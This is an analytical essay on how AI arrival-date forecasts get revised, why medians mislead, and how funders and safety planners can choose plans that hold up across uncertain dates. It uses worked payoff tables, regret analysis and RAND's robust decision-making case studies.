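Gregory Lewis answers the argument in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Only the average of the possible future forecasts, weighted by their likelihood, has to equal today's forecast. If a small move one way is likely and a large move the other way is unlikely, the direction of the revision is predictable even though the forecaster is doing nothing wrong. Lewis imagines someone who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. The next piece of news will probably favour Macron, since he is the favourite, and might raise the figure to 63%. Bad news would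 be more surprising and might cut it to 54%. These numbers balance if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecast would rise slightly most of the time.

Deadlines produce the same effect. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting whether a zero will come up. The correct forecast starts at about 65%. As long as no zero appears, it falls every day, to 61%, 57%, 52% and so on, until it reaches 0% after the last roll.

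Forecasts of *when* something will happen can also drift, and Lewis's reasoning applies directly to AI timelines. Timelines usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the most likely date. New evidence will probably show events following the most likely course, and the forecaster will move the mean earlier. Less often, an obstacle will appear and move the mean much later. In the example with arrivals in 4, 10 or 25 years, suppose the forecaster is about to learn only whether the 25-year case is true. They have a 70% chance of ruling it out, which would make the mean 5.3 years earlier, and a 30% chance of confirming it, which would make the mean 12.3 years later. The same forecast had a 70% chance of moving *later* when the only news was that year 4 had passed. The more likely direction of revision depends on which questions are resolved first.

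Lewis is right that drift alone does not prove bad reasoning, but it can be weak evidence of it. If slow forecasters produce long runs in one direction twice as often as good ones do, then seeing such a run should move the odds that a forecaster is slow from even to two to one. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this kind of momentum in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Changes tended to reverse the next day, probably because of noise. Questions with many forecasters showed slight momentum from one day to the next, but it disappeared after two days. This is reassuring about daily updating, but it does not rule out slowness that lasts for years, which is the kind that matters for AGI.

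Yudkowsky may also have meant, more narrowly, that the recent advances in AI were foreseeable and should not have changed anyone's forecasts. A general theory of updating cannot settle that, because it is a claim about AI.

### How far a probability can be expected to climb

Rational forecasts can drift in a predictable direction, but they cannot be expected to drift very far. In an essay on changing one's mind about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. In general, the chance of multiplying by k is at most 1/k. For example, if a forecaster now at 10% had a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, those cases alone would bring the average future forecast to at least 12%, when it should equal the current 10%.

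The limit also helps identify a mistake that ordinary drift does not explain. Some people expect AI to improve quickly but are shaken when a much better model comes out. If they thought the model was likely, and knew that seeing it would change their minds, most of that change should already have been in their forecast. Carlsmith admits to something similar. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, then more than doubled it soon afterwards, a change that should have seemed less than 50% likely at the time. Carlsmith concluded that the first figure had probably been too low. It is better to admit such an error and adopt the better number than to move slowly to look consistent.

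A similar limit applies to going back and forth. If a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 20% to 30% and then returns to 20%, the rise had at most a 2/3 chance of happening (20/30). The fall had at most a 7/8 chance, because the probability of *no* AGI by 2035 had to go from 70% to 80%. Together, these give at most a 58% chance of one round trip, so a single reversal like the one in 2025 is not unusual. Ten round trips would have less than a 0.5% chance.

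### The trouble with medians

These results all concern probabilities and means, but AI forecasters mostly publish medians, which are not martingales. The econometrics paper *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that quantiles, which include the median, do not obey the law of iterated expectations, the rule that makes revisions to means and probabilities average out to zero.

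In the three-date example, the median is 10 years, because the cumulative probability passes one half at that point. There is a 30% chance that AGI arrives in year 4, which would move the median to 4. If it doesn't arrive then, the median stays at 10, since that date now has a probability of 4/7. The average future median is therefore 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 years, not 10. Because the median can only stay still or move earlier at year 4, anyone who tracked this update across many such forecasts would find a consistent bias towards revising earlier, even though the forecaster had done nothing wrong.

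Medians can also make modest changes of opinion look large. If a forecast has only one percentage point of probability per year around its median, moving ten points from after the median to before it shifts the median by about ten years. In a narrow forecast, the same change would shift the median by months. Forecasts made when AGI seemed half a century away were probably very flat around the median, so part of the large shift since then comes from reporting forecasts as dates rather than probabilities.

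The probability of AGI arriving by a fixed year is a better statistic to follow. Foster and Stine call the sequence of these probabilities a threshold martingale. If the initial probability is π, the squared changes should add up to π(1 − π) on average by the time the answer is known. A higher average over many forecasts suggests a flaw in the method. If forecasters published their probabilities of AGI by 2030 and by 2040 with every update, outsiders could check for this.

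### What the record since 2020 can show

The published record is poor material for judging anyone's rationality. Much of it consists of single dates, often without the width of the distribution behind them, and all of it concerns an event whose arrival is still in dispute. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that nobody can assess the calibration of an individual forecast, because there is only one outcome to compare it with. The various series don't count as many separate forecasts either, because the same few surprises moved all of them.

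Some rough checks are still possible. The most dramatic change was on Metaculus, whose forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 in December 2024. How surprising that is depends on the probability they gave the same outcome in 2020. If it was 10%, a rational crowd had at most a one in five chance of later raising it to 50%, and if it was 5%, at most one in ten. Either would be a surprise worth explaining, but surprises of that size are too common to establish bad reasoning.

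The other changes are less striking. In a year, AI researchers moved their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. If their forecast added about one percentage point of probability per year between those dates, the chance they gave to arrival by 2060 rose from 50% to about 63%. A careful forecaster could have up to a 79% chance, in advance, of making a revision like that. The superforecasters' rise from about 25% to about 40% for the late 2040s could be up to 62.5% likely, ignoring the differences in people and definitions.

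Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which looks like the drift that Yudkowsky complained about but could also happen by chance. If each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. If a long tail of late dates gave each revision a 70% chance of being earlier, all five would be earlier about one time in six.

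Forecasts of nearer milestones are more informative, because many of them can already be checked. Lewis says that detecting sluggishness takes a track record across many questions, and Todd's scoring of past predictions begins to build one. But if AI as a whole speeds up unexpectedly, forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and time horizons will all be too low, so dozens of misses may amount to only a few independent mistakes. The record is decent evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI between 2024 and 2026. It gives much weaker support for the claim that they handled the evidence badly, and no reason to assume that they are still too slow after their latest revisions.

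The case against one particular model, the AI Futures Project's, is stronger. That model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR estimated in November 2026. A result that unlikely is a good reason to doubt the model. The AI Futures Project did doubt it and replaced its dates, as a careful forecaster should after such a surprise.

### What to budget for

A planner can tell that forecasters' dates will move again without deciding whether the forecasters are rational. Using the law of total variance, the planner can estimate how much revision to expect from the forecast's standard deviation and a guess at how much of the variance new evidence will remove before the plan is finished. The table gives the resulting root-mean-square revision of the mean date, in years.

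| Share of variance removed | Standard deviation of 5 years | Standard deviation of 10 years | Standard deviation of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| One third | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| One half | 3.5 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

If a forecast has a standard deviation of twenty years and eighteen months of evidence removes a quarter of its variance, a ten-year revision in that period, like the one that disrupted the funder's training programme, would be ordinary, though it would be extraordinary for a forecast with a standard deviation of five years.

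If the forecast includes some chance that AGI never arrives, it has no mean date, so the planner should use the probability of arrival by a deadline, which is often more useful anyway. Suppose the funder gives a 70% chance that the Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2036, when the programme finishes. The uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the next two years will resolve a third of it, the expected squared change is 0.07, and the root-mean-square change is about 26 percentage points. The funder could, for example, be about equally likely to end up at 96% or 44%. At 96%, few of the students would finish before AI could do their programming, but at 44% most of the original case for the programme would still hold.

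These allowances are on the low side because they cover only what a perfect reasoner would learn. Real forecasters also correct mistakes in their models, change their definitions and overreact to news. If AI forecasters showed the same 20% excess movement as geopolitical forecasters, their typical revisions would be about 10% larger, because movement is measured by squaring revisions. Changes in wording or definition could add much more.

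The allowance has to cover revisions in both directions. A planner who expects the next revision to be earlier *on average*, perhaps because so many past ones were, should adopt an earlier date now. The forecast can stay the same if an earlier revision is just more likely than a later one, as long as the smaller chance of a later date involves a long enough delay to balance the average. The planner should then make sure that the plan could cope with that delay.

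## Why a plan built on one date is fragile, and the objections

Forecasts of advanced AI will probably move again, by years and in either direction, but planners still have to start something now. The simplest method is to take the current median, pick the best plan for that date, and pick again whenever the median changes. The case against this method has three premises:

1. The forecast will change while the plan is under way.
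2. Work takes time to have an effect, and dropping or redirecting it partway through is costly.
3. The best plan for one arrival date is not the best plan for another.

If all three hold, someone who follows the point estimate will sometimes abandon half-finished work to change plans, and then see the forecast return to where it started. They will have lost time and effort even if the final forecast is exactly right.

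Some organisations plan around dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the company's goal of automating AI research by March 2028. Pachocki warned that the date could be quite wrong, but said it was "currently how we plan and organize".

The first premise is the safest of the three. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates sharply earlier, and a week later Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a strong update in the same direction. Three days after that, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued the opposite, using data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's tests were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer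 than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the internal figures doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, real work would lag the tests by about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing. The two sides cannot both be right, so at least one will have to revise its estimates.

The second premise is true of most safety work, though to very different degrees. A switching cost is whatever the change destroys or uses up, such as students' unfinished training, the money a funder spends buying out contracts, or the months before a new team becomes useful. A researcher who moves from one set of model tests to another may lose a few weeks, while a university department that closes may never reopen.

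The third premise fails more often than the other two. In the Forethought essay, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. This is because the best option is often several times better than the runner-up, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best. A timeline revision does no harm if the same plan is best before and after it.

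### A worked example

Suppose a funder can choose among three plans. The Early plan puts everything into quick projects, the Late plan puts everything into training and institutions, and the Mixed plan does some of each. The table shows how much good each plan does, in arbitrary units, if transformative AI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2045.

| Plan | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2045 |
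|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Late | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Mixed | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The forecast then changes twice before 2028. The next table shows the probabilities for the three dates, the median, and the expected payoff of each plan.

| Forecast (2028, 2035, 2045) | Median | Early | Late | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 20%, 40%, 40% | 2035 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Second: 60%, 30%, 10% | 2028 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
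| Third: 30%, 40%, 30% | 2035 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

A funder who follows the median forecast chooses Late, then Early, then Late again. If the payoff depends only on the final plan, minus 1 for each change, this funder gets −2, 6 or 10, depending on the arrival date. A funder who chose Late at the start and never looked at another forecast would get 0, 8 or 12. Following the median therefore lowers the payoff by 2 at every arrival date, including 2035, the last median forecast.

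However, the follower can sometimes do better than a more cautious funder. A funder who chose Mixed and kept it would get 6, 7 or 8, depending on when AI arrives. The follower does far worse than that if AI arrives in 2028 and slightly worse if it arrives in 2035, but gets 10 rather than 8 if it arrives in 2045. The comparison also depends on how much each change of plan subtracts from the follower's payoff. If AI arrives in 2035, the follower falls behind Mixed once each change subtracts more than 0.5. If it arrives in 2045, the follower stays ahead as long as each change subtracts less than 2. The example shows that a funder loses something by following revisions, but not that following them is always a mistake.

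Each change of plan made sense when the funder made it. Under the second forecast, moving from Late to Early raised the expected payoff from 3.6 to 6.4, even after the switching cost. Under the third, moving back to Late raised it from 5.2 to 5.8. The funder was also unlucky. There are limits on how far a rational forecast can be expected to rise and fall, and they imply that a careful forecaster would make a pair of revisions this large at most 19% of the time.

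The follower's worst habit is switching plans after a much smaller revision. If the probabilities go from 49%, 30% and 21% to 51%, 29% and 20%, the median jumps from 2035 to 2028 and the follower drops Late for Early. Yet Mixed has the highest expected payoff both before the revision (6.72) and after it (6.69). The follower spends resources switching from one inferior plan to another because of a shift of two percentage points.

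### When one number is enough

Planning on a single number is sometimes correct. In the 1950s the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil worked out when a planner can treat the mean of an uncertain quantity as if it were certain. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and Simon developed it for problems such as scheduling factory production.

The simplest case is a planner who must choose a finishing date d for a project when the arrival date T is uncertain. Suppose the loss is the square of the gap between them, so that missing by four years is four times as bad as missing by two. The average loss is then

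E[(d − T)²] = (d − E[T])² + Var(T)

The planner cannot change the last term, the variance. The first term is zero when d equals the mean of T, so the planner should aim for the mean whether the forecast spans two years or forty. When the forecast changes, the planner just aims for the new mean.

Simon and Theil showed that the same shortcut works for a series of decisions if the losses are quadratic, the system responds in proportion to what the planner does, and the planner's actions do not alter the random part. The result still holds with a penalty for changing course, as long as the penalty grows with the square of the change. Small corrections then add very little loss, so frequent revisions do little harm.

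Under Simon and Theil's conditions, the right single date to plan around is the mean, which AI forecasters don't usually publish. In the funder's three forecasts, the mean moves from mid-2037 to late 2031 to late 2035, while the median moves from 2035 to 2028 and back to 2035. A planner who met all the conditions but used the median would therefore still aim for the wrong date.

Safety work violates most of these conditions. Under a squared loss, finishing a year late is as bad as finishing a year early, but a safety test that is ready a year too soon is still useful, while one that is ready a year after the danger may be worthless. Suppose each year of lateness does four times as much harm as each year of earliness. The best finishing date is the one by which AI has a 20% chance of having arrived, because the weighted risks of being late and being early are equal there (20% × 4 = 80% × 1).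 In a forecast Lifland described to AXRP, the median for the Automated Coder was about 2032, but the 20% point was around the end of 2027. A planner who weighs lateness this way should therefore aim more than four years ahead of the median.

Many choices in safety work are also all-or-nothing. A funder has to either run a doctoral programme or close it, and cannot shift it a few months earlier each time the mean arrival date changes. Some choices are permanent, such as staking an organisation's credibility on a prediction. Some work, such as a successful campaign to slow AI down, also changes the arrival date T, which Simon and Theil assumed the planner could not affect.

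A few decisions come close to meeting the conditions. For example, a safety team that rents computing power by the month can rent a little more or less after each revision at almost no cost, so following a single number would do little harm.

### What changing dates have cost so far

The best-documented harm is to credibility. In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new model, newspapers reported that the danger had receded. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) described the *AI 2027* scenario as a prediction and gave 2030 as the new date.

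The AI Futures Project found three kinds of error in the coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the year previously given as most likely with the new model's output at its median settings, which is a different statistic. The same four also treated that output as Kokotajlo's view. The website listed the settings as Lifland's, but Kokotajlo is better known, as Lifland told AXRP.

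The group had to publish a correction, add a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, and change which forecaster's settings the website showed first. By Lifland's account, Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, and the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029. Any reader who relaxed after the January headlines about a delay did so within three months of the forecasters moving their dates earlier again. In August Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November they calculated that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount the scenario had not projected until five months later.

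Putting a year in the title made these misreadings more likely. Lifland thinks the title led people to focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 was not the median. But the year may also have helped the scenario spread. The scenario drew more attention than Lifland expected, and Lifland believes many readers rightly came away thinking AGI could arrive soon. None of this coverage shows that a government or funder changed its plans because of the headlines, so any harm beyond the time spent on corrections is hard to judge.

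Ord expects more trouble of this kind when 2027 comes. In the Forethought essay, he warns that if a named year passes without the predicted event, the public may dismiss whoever named it, along with their wider community. Academics may give a year as a median estimate, but Ord thinks most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Anthropic has taken a similar risk. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that "powerful AI", with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could emerge as soon as late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's blog post went further and said "we expect" it in that period. Redwood gave that prediction about a 6% chance, and proposed calling it false if AI plainly could not automate AI research and most remote office work by the start of July 2027. That date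 has not come, and AI has since improved faster than the trend behind Redwood's doubts. The trend put the 50% time horizon at 16 hours at the end of 2026, whereas METR reported up to 27 hours in November, although on a harder set of tasks.

Anthropic should not lose much credibility if its prediction fails. Suppose Anthropic gave the prediction a 50% chance of coming true, Redwood Research gave it 6%, and an observer thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. The chance of a miss is 50% if Anthropic's figure is right and 94% if Redwood's is, so after a miss the observer's confidence in Anthropic's figure should fall from 50% to about 35%. The public is likely to judge more harshly, because headlines rarely include the probability.

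Short timelines can also stop people from starting useful work. Ord nearly did not write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI was too close. He did have time, and he now counts the book among the best things he has done. After it came out, he decided there was no time for another, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Assuming a lead time of five years, a second book begun in 2021 would have been having an effect by 2026. Not writing it was a real loss, though Ord spent those years on other work and nobody can say what the book would have achieved.

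Organisations have changed direction too. In March 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go safely, because it thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. The version on its website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), has "within the next decade" instead. That looser wording would still hold after a five-year delay, which would discredit the 2030 date.

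Some readers worried that if AI stalled, the move would damage the charity's reputation for years. A commenter called untanglerfish asked it to commit publicly to going back if short timelines proved wrong. The charity had at least made a return easier by keeping its older material online. Forecasts then lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026, so an organisation that changed course each time would have done so three times in less than two years.

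80,000 Hours did not do that, but the swings still took it by surprise. Early in 2026 its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, published an explanation of why so many experts expected AGI later, but opinion reversed just as he was finishing the research. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says the explanation may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. A written version, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, now has an update about the reversal at the bottom.

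An explainer is easy to update, but career advice can lead people to do things they cannot easily undo. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, written around the end of 2024, assumed a median of 2027 and told readers to hurry. For example, it said that someone planning to spend a year at an ordinary technology company to earn a credential should consider applying to an AGI company straight away. Jurkovic's median then moved later, but in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Jurkovic added a note that it had returned to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Readers who adjusted their careers to each new median would have rushed, slowed down and rushed again. By Jurkovic's latest estimate, they would have done better to ignore the change in between. Jurkovic gives some of the advice, such as looking after one's health, for a ten-year timeline as much as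 for a three-year one.

None of these accounts quantifies the loss. They also come from people who write publicly about their forecasts, and revisions probably affect them more than they would a civil servant or a laboratory technician.

### Whether the full forecast already covers revisions

A decision theorist could object that the argument adds nothing new. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff over the whole forecast distribution. A complete calculation of that payoff already includes possible future revisions to the forecast and the resources needed to respond to them.

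The funder's example supports this objection. Suppose that when the funder holds the first forecast, there is a one in four chance of it changing to the second. The possible later forecasts have to average out to the present one, so in the other three-quarters of cases the probabilities must become about 7%, 43% and 50%. The funder can now work out the value of each starting plan, allowing for the best response to either change:

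- Start with Late: keep it in three-quarters of cases, for 9.5, and switch to Early in the rest, for 6.4 after the switching cost. The average is 8.7.
- Start with Mixed: switch to Late in three-quarters of cases, for 8.5 after the cost, and keep Mixed in the rest, for 6.5. The average is 8.0.

In this example, Late is still the better start at any switching cost above zero. Mixed looks better only to someone who already knows which revisions are coming. A funder who knew all about the risk of revision, but not which revisions would come, should still have started with Late and accepted that they might later have to pay to switch.

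The objection is therefore right in principle, but it doesn't justify planning on a point estimate. The calculation needs the whole distribution, the chance of each revision and the loss from each change of plan, and a published median gives none of these. Many planners also do a simpler calculation that treats every decision as if it were the first. A funder who held Mixed when the second forecast came out would see 7.4 for Early against 6.5 for Mixed and switch, although the loss from switching brings Early down to 6.4. The full calculation also depends on accurate probabilities, and forecasters' timelines differ by decades. Planners who cannot settle on one distribution need another way to choose, such as looking for a plan that does acceptably under all the distributions they are considering.

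### Why ignoring revisions can be worse

Another objection is that forecasts change because people learn things, so a planner who refuses to respond is ignoring information. In the example, a funder who kept Late after the second forecast would expect 3.6 instead of 6.4. If AI then arrived in 2028, that funder would get nothing, while one who had switched to Early would get 9.

A revision can also change more than the expected date. Davidson argues that METR's November report made AI's takeover of AI research seem closer, and also made it more likely that progress will keep accelerating afterward. Davidson calls the first change strong and the second only moderate. The second matters to planners because a short period of very fast progress would leave less time to respond to warning signs, whatever year it began. Someone who ignored the report because they were tired of changing dates would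 also miss this evidence about speed.

A planner can take a revision seriously without rebuilding the plan, because how much to change depends on how much of the revision the planner believes. Suppose the funder suspects that forecasters overreact, as the geopolitical forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's study did, and so moves only halfway from the first forecast to the second, to 40%, 35% and 25%. Late now has an expected payoff of 5.8. Early has 5.9, but switching lowers that by 1, to 4.9, so the complete reversal that was justified when the funder fully believed the revision is no longer worth making. Mixed has 6.85, or 5.85 after switching, which is barely better than keeping Late.

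Discounting every revision by half would also be a mistake. Over the last two years, people who assumed that faster progress would fade have been wrong, as Todd's misses showed. A funder needs a specific reason to discount a given revision, such as a change in the forecaster's model that has not yet been tested against new evidence.

### Demands that hold at any date

Some people think the safety community has already heard enough about AI timelines. Campaigners for a pause in AI development make the strongest version of this case. They say the risk has been unacceptable for years, and that a pause would be right whether the danger is two years away or twenty. They also argue that a strategy that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with.

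They also describe a common mistake in which people drop projects that would do the most good in 2029 because the median is earlier, then spend months looking for something faster, which usually turns out to be worse. This treats the median as a deadline after which nothing counts. But the original project would have done some good before the median, and AI has a 50% chance of arriving after it.

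This is good advice for anyone who changes projects with every new AI model. It is less convincing as a reason to stop forecasting, because a demand can be right at any date while the best way to achieve it depends on how much time is left. Street protests can begin within weeks, but an international agreement with inspectors and chip tracking might take years to negotiate. A campaign with a limited budget has to decide how to divide its money between the two.

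Some people think the case for a pause depends on timelines, so forecasts affect whether they support one at all. Wiblin declined to sign a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause, having decided that on balance it was not a good idea. By July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down were about to exceed the downsides, citing shorter timelines as part of the reason. Forecasts can also persuade officials who have never thought about AGI, though a forecast precise enough to get attention invites an argument about the date.

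Campaigners also risk their credibility if they justify a pause by saying that AGI is imminent. Ord advises safety advocates to be less willing to make claims that would discredit them if AI took a long time to arrive. Campaigners can make the same demand without predicting a date by arguing that nobody knows when AGI will come and that the world is not ready for it.

A milder version of the objection is that only a few revisions matter much. On this view, whether the median is six or fifteen years away makes little difference to what anyone should do now, but a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years should make a large one.

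The funder's payoffs fit this view quite well. If the chance of arrival in 2028 is only 10% and the other 90% moves from 2035 to 2045, the median moves by ten years but Late remains the best plan. More generally, if the chance of arrival in 2028 is p and the rest is split equally between the two later dates, the expected payoffs are 3 + 7p for Early, 10 − 10p for Late and 7.5 − 1.5p for Mixed. Late is best when p is below about 29%, Early is best when it is above about 53%, and Mixed is best in between. A rise in p from 20% to 50% therefore changes the best plan from Late to Mixed, but Late remains best if p rises from 5% to 25%.

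This funder could ignore most news about timelines and ask forecasters only whether the chance of arrival in 2028 had crossed 29% or 53%. A funder with different plans would have different thresholds, and would have to estimate the payoffs of those plans before knowing which changes in the forecast mattered.

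## Robust decision-making: choosing plans that do acceptably at many dates

The funder's thresholds of 29% and 53% are useful only with an estimate of how likely an early arrival is, and informed people's estimates differ widely. Lifland and colleagues think Top-Expert-Dominating AI could well arrive before 2028. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, according to the written summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

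Robust decision-making is a way to plan without first settling this disagreement. Planners test each plan against many possible futures and look for a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of them.

### Deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, use the term "deep uncertainty" when the people making a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model best connects actions to consequences. By contrast, someone betting on a fair roulette wheel doesn't know where the ball will land but does know the odds.

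AI timelines fit both parts of this definition. Forecasters disagree about the dates, and nobody has a tested model of how much good a ten-year training programme does if AI arrives in its eighth year. Waiting for better evidence may not help. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

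Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out their method for such situations in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", is to make a best estimate of the future and choose the best plan for it. This works well when the prediction is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

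### Starting from the plan

Robust decision-making reverses the usual order by starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it fails. It has five steps:

1. Planners agree on their goals, the plans they are considering and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
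4. The planners amend the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.
5. The planners compare how much each version would cost or demand of them with how often it fails.

Forecasts matter mainly at the end of the analysis, when planners ask whether the conditions under which a plan fails are likely enough to worry about. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the purpose of the computing as improving decisions rather than predictions.

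*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026) explains the method with the board game Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else. A better-prepared player picks a general policy, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, and tests it on billions of simulated games. If the policy tends to fail in the endgame, the player can still start the next game with it and work on the endgame in the meantime.

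### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, used the method to revise its 2005 plan for supplying a fast-growing region. The original plan aimed to raise groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but did not account for climate change. RAND helped the agency reexamine it in 2007.

The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures extending to 2030. They varied the climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. The agency considered the plan to have failed if the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

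The model included six uncertain factors, but the plan failed when three conditions occurred together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imports more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

The agency could greatly reduce this weakness without changing its initial actions. If it checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted once the gap passed a set size, the plan failed in about 30 futures instead of about 120. Making every available improvement at the outset would have removed almost all the failures but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the regular checks along with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, a combination that failed in 25 futures.

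These counts can be read as probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the original plan would fail, only if all 200 futures are equally likely, and the method does not require that assumption. The failures are also simulated, and the account comes from the organisation that developed the method. It is good evidence that the agency found and reduced a weakness, but not of how much money the agency will save. Lempert and colleagues say that even customers who doubted climate change came to support the new plan.

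RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows the risk of relying on a single assumed value. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office could not predict whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack, so they assumed it would not and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors, varying compensation from zero to 100%, and found that almost any level above zero would have reversed that conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. A safety plan that assumes one arrival date could go wrong in the same way.

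### The training programme in 36 futures

The funder can try the method on a small scale. Suppose the ten-year training programme starts at the beginning of 2027 and three things are uncertain:

- AI arrives at the start of 2028, 2030, 2033, 2036, 2040 or 2045.
- The first graduates are ready to do useful work after four, six or eight years.
- Safety researchers either stay useful after AI arrives or do not.

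This gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 futures. Suppose the programme fails if its first graduates get fewer than three years of useful work. If researchers stay useful after AI arrives, the programme never fails. If they don't, the first graduates get the following numbers of useful years.

| Arrival | Ready after 4 years | Ready after 6 years | Ready after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
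| 2033 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2036 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2040 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 2045 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The programme fails in 10 of the 36 futures. In nine of those 10, AI arrives by 2033 *and* researchers are no longer useful afterwards. As in the water plan, one bad condition is usually not enough to cause failure. The funder should therefore put some effort into learning what human safety researchers could still do after AI arrives, as well as estimating the date.

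The next step is to amend the plan. Suppose the funder moves some of the money into one-year fellowships, and the first fellows start useful work at the beginning of 2028. If their work is counted, the plan now fails in only six futures, and in all six AI arrives by 2030 and researchers lose their usefulness. But the programme would train fewer doctoral students, which would be a loss if AI came late. A proper analysis would use thousands of futures and estimate how much the research reduces risk, instead of counting years of work.

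### Regret

Planners who know where each plan fails still need a rule for choosing between them. One rule uses regret, the gap between a plan's payoff in a given future and the payoff of the best available plan in that future. Among the funder's original three plans, the best payoff is 10 if AI arrives in 2028, 8 in 2035 and 12 in 2045. The Mixed plan achieves 6, 7 and 8, so its regrets are 4, 1 and 4.

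| Plan | Regret in 2028 | Regret in 2035 | Regret in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Late | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the funder chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Mixed. The calculation uses no probabilities, so the choice stays the same under all three of the funder's forecasts. A funder who chose the highest expected payoff each time, ignoring switching costs, would go from Late to Early to Mixed. Keeping Mixed throughout has an expected payoff 0.8 lower than those choices under the first forecast, 0.9 lower under the second, and the same under the third.

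That is a small loss in exchange for never having to change course, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2028 falls to 2% and the rest is split equally between the two later dates. Late then has an expected payoff of 9.8 and Mixed has 7.5, but a funder who follows the rule still chooses Mixed.

The rule also depends indirectly on probabilities, because the funder uses them to decide which dates to include. If the funder leaves out 2028 as too unlikely, Late has no regret at either remaining date and becomes the best choice. A small revision to those probabilities can therefore still change the plan if it leads the funder to add or remove a date.

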